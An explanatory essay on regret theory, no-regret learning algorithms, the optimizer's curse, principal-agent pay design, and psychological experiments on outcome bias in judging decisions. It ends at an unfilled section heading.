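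In a common form of the theory, the chooser compares two actions in each state of the world and weights the difference by a function Q. At Quiet Pond, the gamble is better by $100 with probability 0.8, and the sure money is better by $200 with probability 0.2. The man gambles if

0.8 × Q(100) > 0.2 × Q(200)

If Q(200) is twice Q(100), the comparison is 80 against 40, and he follows expected value. Regret theorists assume that people give large differences more than their proportional weight. If missing $200 matters more than four times as much to him as missing $100, he takes the sure money. Regret theory can therefore explain a choice that looks like a mistake to someone who counts only the money.

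The cost is that preferences can go round in a circle. Consider three lottery tickets that pay according to the roll of one die.

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $0 | $100 | $200 |
| Ticket B | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| Ticket C | $200 | $0 | $100 |

B pays $100 more than A on four of the six faces, and A pays $200 more than B on the other two. Someone who gives large differences extra weight prefers A. By the same reasoning they prefer B to C, and C to A. Preferences like these are *intransitive*. A person who holds A would pay a dollar to exchange it for C, another dollar to exchange C for B, and a third dollar to get A back. They would then be $3 poorer and hold the ticket they started with.

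In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to choices among more than two actions and showed that nobody could then pump such a person for money until they went bankrupt. This removes the most alarming consequence, but the preferences between pairs of tickets still form a circle. Each ticket pays $0, $100 or $200 with equal probability, so it is hard to see why a rational person should pay anything to swap one for another. The theory needs an answer to that if it is used to judge people's decisions, though not if it is only used to describe how they behave.

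### Regret over many rounds

Computer scientists use regret to measure how well a person or program learns from repeated decisions. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K actions and then sees the reward every action would have given. *External regret* is the total reward of the best single action, repeated in every round, minus the learner's total reward. The learner doesn't know at the start which action will be best.

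Suppose the man receives the Quiet Pond offer a hundred times and the gamble pays on exactly eighty of them. If he always gambles, he earns $24,000. Always taking the sure money would have earned him $20,000, so his external regret is zero. His hindsight regret, added up over every spin, is 20 × $200 = $4,000, because it compares him with somebody who knew every result in advance.

The obvious way to learn is to choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this is optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. But this method, like any other that doesn't use randomness, can fail completely against an *adversary*, an imagined opponent who sets the payoffs to make the learner do badly. An adversary who can predict the learner's next choice can give that action a payoff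 of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing in T rounds, while at least one action would have earned T/2 or more if chosen every round.

Learners can avoid this by choosing actions at random, with probabilities that depend on past results. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes an algorithm that researchers in several fields discovered independently. Suppose each action has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and the learner aims to keep its total loss low.

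1. Pick a learning rate η (eta) of at most 1/2, and give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight.
3. Observe the cost of every action, including those not chosen.
4. Multiply each action's weight by (1 − η × its cost), and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and η = 1/2. If A has a loss of 1 in the first round and B has a loss of 0, their weights become 0.5 and 1, and the learner chooses A with probability 1/3 in the second round. If the losses are the same in the second round, that probability falls to 1/5 in the third.

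After T rounds, the learner's expected total cost exceeds that of the best fixed action by at most ηT + (ln K)/η, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting η to the square root of (ln K)/T makes these two terms equal and gives

expected external regret ≤ 2√(T ln K)

The proof uses the total weight, which starts at K. Each round reduces it by a proportion equal to η times the learner's expected loss, so if the learner's cumulative loss is large, the total weight must be very small. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best action, which shrinks slowly because that action's losses are small. The learner's cumulative loss therefore can't be much higher than the best action's.

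With ten actions, the bound is about 30 after 100 rounds, or 0.30 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is about 303, or 0.03 per round. Researchers call this "no-regret" learning because the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, although the total may keep growing. Extra actions raise the bound fairly little, so a thousand actions instead of ten would raise it from 303 to about 526 after 10,000 rounds.

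The bound needs no assumption about how the losses are generated. An adversary may set them knowing the learner's current probabilities, as long as he can't foresee the random draw, and the learner still won't do much worse than the best fixed action. The adversary can nevertheless make the learner do badly by giving every action a high loss. Low external regret therefore shows only that no single action would have done much better.

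### Ten thousand coin tosses

The same decisions can have very different regrets depending on the benchmark. Suppose someone guesses the results of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and their loss is the number of wrong guesses. They should expect about 5,000 mistakes whatever method they use. The best sequence of guesses in hindsight has no mistakes, so their regret against it is about 5,000, or T/2 for T tosses. Nobody could have done better except by luck, so this regret doesn't measure the quality of their guessing.

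External regret compares the guesser only with "always heads" and "always tails". After 10,000 fair tosses, the more common side is ahead by about 80 on average. Someone who always guesses heads therefore has a *realised regret* of roughly 80 if tails comes out ahead, and zero if heads does. Their *expected regret*, the average over all possible results, is about 40. All of it comes from choosing the better of the two strategies after seeing the results. If the comparison strategy had to be chosen before the first toss, the expected regret would be zero, because both strategies have 5,000 expected mistakes.

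Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used this effect to prove that no algorithm can improve on multiplicative weights by more than a constant factor. If coin tosses decide the losses, every learner has an expected total loss of T/2, but the luckiest of the K actions will do better by an amount that grows with √(T ln K). Even a perfect learner therefore has some regret.

A large external regret can still be a sign of poor decisions. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone keeps guessing at random. Over 10,000 tosses, they make about 5,000 mistakes, while always guessing heads would make about 4,000, so their regret is about 1,000. Multiplicative weights would have kept expected regret below 167. Chance doesn't plausibly explain a gap that large, so we can reasonably conclude that the guesser missed a pattern they could have learned.

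A single realised regret is much weaker evidence. The man who gambles and loses at Quiet Pond has a regret of $200, although he made the better choice.

### Regretting one kind of choice

A learner can do as well as every fixed action and still make the same mistake repeatedly. A commuter, for example, might have taken the coast road on 50 days and the motorway on 50 others, when a back road was also available.

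| Minutes by each route | Coast road | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 50 days she took the coast road | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| On the 50 days she took the motorway | 60 | 40 | 50 |

She spent 4,000 minutes travelling. She would have spent the same time taking the back road every day, and 5,000 minutes taking only the coast road or only the motorway, so her external regret is zero. But she would have saved 500 minutes by taking the back road on the days she took the coast road.

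*Swap regret* measures how much lower the learner's total loss would have been if they had replaced each action, in all the rounds where they chose it, with the action that would have done best in those rounds. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to convert any algorithm with vanishing external regret per round into one with vanishing swap regret per round.

Economists care about swap regret because of its connection to *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by replacing any action with another, given what they can infer from that action about what the others are doing. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green can expect the crossing traffic to stop, so she does best to go, while a driver who sees red can expect it to go, so she does best to stop. The better-known Nash equilibrium also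 requires the players to choose independently, which the two drivers don't.

Having no swap regret is the same condition applied to a record of past play. Over all the rounds when a player chose a given action, switching to any other single action would not have done better in total. If every player's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, their joint record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, even if none of them is looking for one. Hartline notes that vanishing external regret leads only to a *coarse* correlated equilibrium. Players then can't gain by committing in advance to one fixed action, but they might still gain, as the commuter might, by changing their response to a particular signal.

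The difference also matters when an opponent tries to exploit the learner. If the opponent commits to a fixed strategy, the learner eventually finds the best response to it. Against some learners with low external regret, the opponent can earn more by changing strategy over time than by committing to a fixed one, but low swap regret prevents this.

### When actions change later outcomes

All of these calculations change the learner's actions and hold everything else fixed. That makes sense for coin tosses, but it can be badly misleading when today's action affects tomorrow's payoffs. For example, a shop might charge either a low or a high price each day and get more customers if the previous day's price was low.

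| Today's takings | Yesterday's price was low | Yesterday's price was high |
|---|---|---|
| Low price today | $200 | $60 |
| High price today | $300 | $100 |

An owner who always charges the high price takes $100 a day. If she had cut the price on any one day, she would have taken only $60 that day, because few customers would have come, so her external regret is zero. But she would have taken $200 a day if she had charged the low price all along.

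Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* for cases like this. It compares the learner's total with what the learner would have earned by taking the best fixed action from the start, including that action's effects on later rounds. The owner's policy regret is $100 a day. An owner who always charges the low price instead has no policy regret, but her external regret is $100 a day, because on each day a high price would have brought in $300 from the customers she had already attracted.

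A learner can also have low external regret while playing badly. Suppose some action causes every action to incur the maximum loss in the next round. A learner who keeps choosing it will have low external regret because every alternative looks equally bad. Raman Arora and colleagues wrote that such a learner "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary reacts to the learner. The results about equilibrium still hold, since they describe how the players end up behaving. But a player with no swap regret can't assume they would have earned less by playing differently from the beginning.

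Policy regret is harder to keep low. Suppose the adversary assigns the same positive loss to every action in all later rounds if the learner's first action was a particular one, and zero loss otherwise. A learner who happens to choose that action has zero external regret, since all actions then have the same loss, but their policy regret grows in proportion to T. For any learner there is an adversary of this kind, so no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory.

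A guarantee is possible if an action's effects last for only a limited number of rounds. Raman Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a block of rounds, average the results, and treat the block as one round of an ordinary learning algorithm. Effects left over from the previous action then distort only the start of each block. For learners who see only the result of the action they chose, the bound on policy regret grows with T to the power 2/3, rather than with its square root. With two actions whose effects last one extra round, the main term of the bound is about 43,000 over a million rounds, against about 3,100 for ordinary regret. Using this method, the shop owner would keep each price for several days before comparing the takings.

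## What can realised outcomes reveal that predictions cannot?

Measuring regret means comparing a choice with its alternatives, but people seldom learn how the alternatives would have turned out. They can usually compare the result with their forecast, though. A single comparison reveals little, but a long run of them can expose errors in how people forecast. A run of results can also help an outsider who couldn't observe someone's choices directly judge how well that person chooses.

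### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average zero for projects of any given true value, the chosen project will tend to fall short of its estimate. A project can have the highest estimate because it is better or because the firm overestimated it, so picking the highest estimate favours overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

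In the simplest case in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so all three are too low only one time in eight, and the highest is an overestimate the other seven times. The highest estimate averages about 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, this is also the expected disappointment, in standard deviations. The paper reports that it rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty.

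Real options usually differ in value, which weakens the effect because the best option is often chosen despite the errors. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler reported that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the chooser then finds the best option 92% of the time.

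The better-known *winner's curse* works in a similar way. According to Thaler (1988), three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first discussed it in 1971. When several firms bid for the same drilling rights, the firm that most overestimated the oil is likely to win. In the optimizer's curse, a single chooser with no rivals is misled by comparing their own estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same mechanism to explain why the checkout lanes people choose tend to be slower than they expected. The mechanism also affects anyone who estimates the value of several policies from recorded data and adopts the one with the highest estimate.

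In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the firm overestimate what its choice is worth, but doesn't mean that the firm chose badly. He and two colleagues had independently studied a version in which a person makes many choices, each between two options. Picking the better-looking option each time was sensible, but adding up the estimates for the chosen options exaggerated the value of the whole plan.

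### Correcting the estimates

The firm can correct for the curse before it sees any results. An unbiased estimate is right on average for projects with a given true value, but the firm needs to know the average true value of projects with a given estimate. To work that out, it needs a *prior*, a description of how true values vary before anyone estimates them.

Suppose true values have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and the errors are independent of them, with a variance of σ². The estimates then have a variance of τ² + σ², and only the share τ²/(τ² + σ²) comes from real differences between projects. If both distributions are normal, the expected true value of a project with estimate V is

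m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

This formula *shrinks* each estimate toward the prior mean, and shrinks it further if the errors are large. Smith and Winkler called this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism".

Suppose a firm chooses among ten projects whose true values average $100,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The errors in its estimates have the same standard deviation, so it should halve each estimate's distance from $100,000. The estimates have a standard deviation of about $14,100, and the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about $121,800. The corrected forecast is $110,900, which is also the chosen project's average true value, so the expected disappointment is zero. The firm still gains $10,900 on average by choosing the project with the highest estimate instead of choosing at random.

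Here the correction lowers the forecast without changing the choice. If some estimates are more reliable than others, it can also change the choice. Suppose one project has an estimate of $130,000 with a standard error of $20,000, and another has an estimate of $115,000 with a standard error of $5,000. The correction shrinks the first estimate to $106,000 and the second to $112,000, so the firm should choose the second project, even though its original estimate was lower.

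All of this depends on the prior. The next table shows what happens in the ten-project example if the firm is wrong about how much true values vary.

| Standard deviation the firm assumes for true values | Average forecast for the chosen project | Average true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $121,800 | $110,900 | $10,900 |
| $20,000 (too wide) | $117,400 | $110,900 | $6,500 |
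| $10,000 (correct) | $110,900 | $110,900 | $0 |
| $5,000 (too narrow) | $104,400 | $110,900 | −$6,500 |

A firm that overestimates how much projects vary will correct its forecasts too little, and one that underestimates the variation will correct them too much and be pleasantly surprised on average. The prior mean also has to be right. If the firm thinks projects average $100,000 and they actually average $90,000, its corrected forecasts will be $5,000 too high. Unless two mistakes happen to cancel, the correction removes the expected disappointment only if the prior is right.

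The firm can learn something about the prior from the estimates. If it knows the variance of its errors, it can subtract that from the variance of the estimates, which leaves roughly the variance of the true values. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a more flexible version for large collections of experiments, in which each experiment has its own shrinkage factor. But comparing estimates with one another cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. If the analyst forgot a tax that costs every project $5,000, every estimate will be $5,000 higher than it should be, but the variance of the estimates will be the same.

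The firm can find this kind of mistake by looking at results. A project's result isn't subject to the curse, because the firm didn't use that result to choose the project. A second, independent estimate of the chosen project would also avoid the curse, but the analyst might forget the tax again.

If luck moves each project's result up or down by about $20,000, an average shortfall of $10,900 would be hard to notice in one project. Over 25 projects, however, the average gap between estimate and result would typically differ from its expected value by only a little over $4,000, so the firm could be fairly confident that its forecasts were too high. It should not conclude that its analysts are dishonest, because honest and unbiased analysts would produce the same shortfall if nobody corrected for the curse.

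### What a track record shows

Outcomes can also be evidence about the person who made the decisions. Suppose sound deciders succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 70%, and a judge who can't see anyone's reasoning knows only the results. Each result multiplies the odds that someone is sound by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result for a sound decider divided by its probability for a poor one:

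success: 0.80 / 0.70 = 8/7

failure: 0.20 / 0.30 = 2/3

If the judge starts with even odds, one success raises the probability that the decider is sound from 50% to about 53%, and one failure lowers it to 40%. A failure changes the probability more because poor deciders fail one and a half times as often as sound ones, while sound deciders succeed only a seventh more often than poor ones.

Over many decisions, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds. For a sound decider, the log odds rise on average by

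0.8 × ln(8/7) + 0.2 × ln(2/3) = 0.10683 − 0.08109 ≈ 0.0257

per decision. To go from even odds to 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, they must rise by ln 20, which is about 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0257 gives about 116 decisions. This is only an average. Roughly one sound decider in ten would be so unlucky over 116 decisions that the record would make them look more like a poor one.

Most managers never make 116 comparable decisions. If poor deciders succeeded only half the time, the same calculation would give about 16, because results are much more informative when sound and poor deciders differ more. The results must also be reasonably independent. A hundred oil investments that all fail because the oil price collapsed may be little better than one observation. The cases must be similarly difficult, or the judge must adjust for the differences, because hospitals that send their hardest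 cases to their best surgeons may find that those surgeons have the worst results.

A judge who can examine the reasoning behind a decision has much less need of its results. Baron and Hershey illustrate what results can add when the judge can't do this, using an experiment in which nurses read about another nurse who had left a bed railing down. If the patient then fell out, a reader could reasonably infer that the patient had been restless or confused and that the nurse should have noticed, so the fall would be evidence about what the nurse knew. Baron and Hershey add that a judge can't learn anything about the decision maker's values from results.

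The same two psychologists returned to the subject in *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Justified?* (1992) and *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Warranted?* (1995). Lipshitz replied that the first paper's criticism of earlier research rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning "if A then B, and B, therefore A". Here, that would mean arguing that poor decisions tend to fail, this decision failed, and therefore it was probably poor.

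The argument is invalid as it stands because it ignores how common poor decisions are. If nine deciders in ten are sound, the odds that someone is sound start at 9 to 1, and a failure reduces them to 6 to 1. The person who failed is still about 86% likely to be sound, but that is down from 90%, so a judge who ignored the failure would also be wrong. Judging by outcomes is justified if the judge gives each result no more weight than its likelihood ratio warrants and doesn't already know what the result is evidence for.

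### Paying for results

Employers face a similar problem when they can't see how hard someone works. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström studied a *principal*, such as an employer, who hires an *agent* to do a job. The agent dislikes effort and risk. The principal sees the result, which depends on effort and luck, but not the effort. If she could see the effort, she could offer a fixed wage on condition that the agent worked hard, whatever the result. When she can't, she has to make his pay depend on the result.

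Holmström gave a simple version for two levels of effort in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). In the best contract, the pay for each result satisfies

1 / u′(pay) = λ + μ × (1 − probability of the result with low effort / probability with high effort)

Here u′ is the value of an extra dollar to the agent, λ sets the general level of pay, and μ is a positive number that depends on how hard it is to motivate him. Pay depends on the result only through the likelihood ratio. The agent gets a bonus for results that hard work makes more likely and a penalty for results that it makes less likely.

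Suppose careful work raises the chance of success from 70% to 80%, and is as unpleasant for the agent as losing about $2,000 from a salary of $100,000. The bracket is then 1/8 for a success and −1/2 for a failure. If his utility grows with the square root of his pay, the cheapest contract that makes careful work worth his while pays $104,040 for a success and $84,640 for a failure. The gap has to be nearly ten times the $2,000 because careful work changes the result only one time in ten. He would be equally happy with a fixed $100,000, but his pay under this contract averages $100,160, and the extra $160 compensates him for the risk.

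Holmström points out that in the model the principal already knows the agent will work hard, because she designed the contract to make him do so. She sets lower pay for failure in order to influence his choice in advance, not because a failure makes her doubt his effort. An employer can therefore have good reason to cut someone's pay after a failure while believing that he made the right decision.

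Under Holmström's *informativeness principle*, which Steven Shavell reached independently, an additional signal is valuable for setting an agent's pay if and only if it carries information about what the agent did, beyond what the principal can already learn from the result. Any such signal has some value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and use. The principle may fail if contracts must be simple, such as a fixed commission rate. Even so, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard it as the most robust result about hidden effort, and that researchers have used it to test whether chief executives' pay is efficient.

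In burglary insurance, for example, suppose that locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence of carelessness, but the size of the loss provides no further evidence, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge the same deductible for every burglary and cover the rest of the loss, however large. Similarly, a farm worker shouldn't be penalised for a crop that a natural disaster destroyed, and a repairman should earn more if the machine broke down because of a part he doesn't maintain.

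A better result can even be evidence of less effort. Suppose a careful salesman sells about 50 cars in a bad year and 100 in a good one, while a lazy salesman sells about 40 and 90. An employer who doesn't know what kind of year it was should be more impressed by 50 sales than by 90. If she can see what other salesmen sold, she can work out what kind of year it was and judge each more accurately. Economists have proposed doing the same for chief executives by comparing each company with its competitors. Holmström largely agrees, but warns against removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because they should take the price into account when they invest.

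Principals also benefit from waiting if some of the evidence arrives late. Holmström thought it was clearly unsound that companies in the 1990s let executives sell their stock options so quickly.

### Sound gambles that agents refuse

Better information lets the principal motivate the agent while exposing the agent to less risk. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of a surgeon, whom a hospital can't watch all the time. If the hospital paid her only by whether her patients recovered, she would bear a lot of risk that had nothing to do with her skill, and she would want higher pay. The problem would disappear if she didn't mind risk, because a risk-neutral agent could pay the principal a fixed fee, keep the entire result, and so have every reason to make the best decisions.

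Most people do mind risk, so McNamee and Celona were right to worry that judging people by results would discourage them from taking chances. Holmström's lecture includes a formula that makes it possible to calculate when this happens. Suppose a manager receives a share α of her results on top of a salary, and the results have a variance of σ². She values the risk in her pay at −½rα²σ², where r measures how much she dislikes risk. The share that best balances effort against risk is

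α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant. The share should be smaller if results are noisier, if she is more averse to risk, or if she responds less to incentives.

Suppose her results have a standard deviation of $100,000. With r = 0.02 and c″ = 0.02, counting money in thousands of dollars, the best share is 1 / (1 + 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.02) = 20%. She then discovers a separate gamble that would add $10,000 to the firm's expected profit, also with a standard deviation of $100,000. Her 20% share of the gain is worth $2,000 on average, but the extra risk costs her ½ × 0.02 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 4, or $4,000, so she turns the gamble down. She would accept it with a 5% share, which would gain her $500 on average at a risk cost of $250, but she would refuse it with any share above 10%.

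The gamble is worth taking even after accounting for her dislike of risk, since $10,000 is more than $4,000. If the firm knew about the gamble, it could offer her a little over $2,000 in fixed pay to accept, and both would be better off. But the firm may never hear about an opportunity she quietly rejected, and it won't show up in her results.

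## How far does knowing the outcome distort the judgement of a decision?

Someone who already knows the odds and the reasoning behind a decision learns nothing more about its quality from the result, so a win or a loss shouldn't change their judgement of it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can judge decisions this way, and in most of their experiments the outcome still changes the judgement.

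Knowing the outcome can distort the judgement of a decision through two errors. With *hindsight bias*, people who know what happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. With *outcome bias*, people rate a decision by its result even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. His participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how probable each of four endings had been. Readers who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while readers who had been told that the British won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff also asked people who knew an ending to answer as if they didn't, or to guess the answers of readers who didn't, but their estimates for that ending were still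 too high.

The two errors can add up. In a 1996 study by LaBine and LaBine, participants read about a therapist whose patient had talked of harming someone. The therapist did not warn that person. Participants who read that the victim was seriously injured were more likely to call the therapist negligent and also rated the attack as more foreseeable. They may have blamed the therapist more because the danger now seemed obvious, because the injuries were so bad, or both. Baron and Hershey told their participants the probabilities in order to isolate the direct effect of the result.

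### An operation with an 8% risk of death

For their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up a job he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

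The students rated the physician's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), where 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good. Their instructions were to judge the quality of the thinking.

If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. On years of life alone, the operation would be the worse choice only if the risk of death exceeded one in three. A reader with hindsight bias would have to remember the 8% risk as more than one in three to condemn the physician on those grounds, while a reader with outcome bias can condemn him without misremembering anything.

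The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher after a success. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons, lower in 9%, and the same in 46%. Each student saw both versions, some way apart, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The results therefore probably understate how much the outcome would sway someone who saw only one version.

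Readers might have suspected that a physician knew more than the case described, so Baron and Hershey looked separately at versions in which the patient made the decision. The difference was smaller but still 0.48 points.

The effect also varied a lot between cases. It was largest in a case where a physician chose between two diagnostic tests. On the stated figures, both tests gave the patient the same 59% chance of successful treatment, but the students rated the choice more than a point lower when the later operation failed. In another case, a physician ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection, and the ratings didn't depend on whether the infection cleared up.

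### Rating the spin of a wheel

In the Quiet Pond experiment, 40 students rated the man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. These were their average ratings:

| | The gamble pays $300 | The gamble pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| He gambles | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| He takes the sure $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The result of the spin changed the students' rating of the gamble by 14 points. On average across the two results, they rated the sure money about 12 points above the gamble, so the result affected their ratings slightly more than the man's choice did. Preferring the sure money isn't necessarily a mistake, because the better choice depends on the man's values, but the result is irrelevant to the quality of his decision whatever he values.

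In the bottom row, the man has $200 in both cases, and only the prize he passed up is different. The students still thought better of him when the gamble would have lost. Their ratings seem to have fallen as his hindsight regret rose. A regret of $200 lowered the rating of the gamble by 14 points, and a regret of $100 lowered the rating of the sure money by about 6. Across all the pairs of gambles in the experiment, the outcome a person received shifted the rating by 9.9 points on average, and the outcome they missed shifted it by 5.0.

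Baron and Hershey suggested several reasons why people judge decisions by their outcomes. "Bad results come from bad decisions" is a useful rule when little else is known, and people may keep applying it even when they know everything relevant. They may also think of luck as a personal quality of some decision makers. Or the result may draw attention to one side of the argument, so that a patient's death in surgery makes the risk of death seem a stronger objection to operating.

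The idea about attention was the easiest to test. After each rating, students scored the importance of the arguments for and against the choice. As predicted, they scored the arguments in favour as more important after a good outcome when a physician had decided on surgery and when the man had taken a gamble. The outcome had no clear effect on these scores when a patient had decided on the same surgery or when the man had turned a gamble down, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

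### Do people think the outcome should count?

Someone who calls a choice "a bad decision" may just mean that it ended badly. If the students understood the question this way, they answered it correctly. Baron and Hershey therefore asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven who said no still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

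A later experiment with 29 people used ratings only from those who said the outcome should not count. To rule out several reasons for counting the outcome, the instructions said that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation, had no say in who did, and knew nothing relevant that the reader didn't. The bias was small, at 2.9 points on the scale from −30 to 30, but statistically significant. Participants also predicted the physician's future competence, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor, and they predicted less competence after bad results. One participant who defended using the outcome wrote that a good one "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

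The last experiment ruled out the possibility that seeing both versions of a case had made people think the outcome must matter. The participants were 111 students in Baron's class on decision making. Each imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. The ordinary deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, while the mystery deck had an unknown mix of red and black. In one condition, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck and drew again. Both cards were red for some participants and black for others.

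A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to think that the deck contains more red cards than black, so the classmate should have stayed with it after a red card and switched after a black one. The classmate who lost both times had chosen better than the one who won. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate make their next choices for them, and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Across all conditions, only one of the participants who showed the bias gave the result as a reason.

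### A larger replication

All of these samples were small, especially the first. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. They registered their main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

| | 1988: success | 1988: death | 2023: success | 2023: failure |
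|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The difference between success and failure was 1.36 points (1.10 standard deviations) for the physician's decision and 0.86 points (0.77 standard deviations) for the patient's. Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 standard deviations large.

Some features of the new study may have made the effect larger. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer whether the operation had succeeded, which drew their attention to the result and may have led them to think it mattered. The study also used only one of the original stories. Some participants objected that a physician had no right to make the choice for a patient. Even this objection depended partly on the result, because 29 people raised an ethical concern about the physician after a failure and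 only 16 did after a success.

The new participants also disagreed with the original students about whether people should take the outcome into account. Aiyer and colleagues had them answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, and they still rated successful decisions 0.75 points higher than failed ones. That is 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08 standard deviations.

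For most of this sample, then, outcome bias was consistent with their own rule for judging decisions, which decision analysts reject. But they may not have held that rule very firmly. They stated it only after rating the decision, and those who had read about a success thought outcomes were slightly more important (4.44) than did those who had read about a failure (4.20).

People who read about a success also thought that the decision maker was more responsible for his decision, and that more people would have made the same choice. An exploratory analysis attributed about 15% of the outcome's effect to this change in how normal the choice seemed. The result for responsibility surprised Aiyer and colleagues, because in earlier research people had held a driver more responsible for an accident when the injuries were severe. The two findings may not conflict, however, since people may take responsibility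 to mean credit after a success and blame after a crash.

### Doctors, jurors and coaches

Knowing the outcome also affects experts, not just students and online volunteers with little practice at judging medical decisions. In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28.

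These shifts are very large for people who do the same work as expert witnesses and hospital review panels. But the case descriptions gave no probabilities, so a reviewer could have taken a severe injury as a sign of something the description left out.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants to decide, at an imagined hearing, whether a city should pay for an extra precaution against its river flooding. About 24% thought it should. Others acted as jurors after a flood, with parallel evidence, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution. The jurors also judged the flood more probable, so hindsight bias was at least part of the cause of the difference.

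The result of a close game is nearly random, and professional coaches have strong reasons to judge their strategy correctly. A basketball team that loses by one point has played about as well as one that wins by one point, and the coach knows the margin. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) compares what professional coaches did after narrow wins and narrow losses, using changes to the starting line-up to measure changes in strategy. Coaches changed strategy more often after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and gave almost no information about how good the strategy was. The coaches may have understood this and made changes anyway to keep their jobs, since an owner or a crowd with outcome bias may demand changes after a defeat.

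Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the post. Some bounce in and others bounce out, and for shots from similar positions the difference is mostly luck. They found that players whose shots went in received better ratings from evaluators and better treatment from their managers. They described this as a violation of Holmström's informativeness principle.

Managers can't see a player's effort or skill perfectly, but a laboratory experiment can make effort visible. Brownback and Kuhn, also in 2019, showed principals exactly how much effort an agent had put into a task whose result also depended on luck. The principals still judged unlucky agents more harshly than lucky ones who had worked equally hard. Third parties with nothing to gain or lose were just as biased, so disappointment over lost money can't be the whole explanation. Both groups also tended to believe that lucky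 agents were harder workers in general.

### Could the judges be right?

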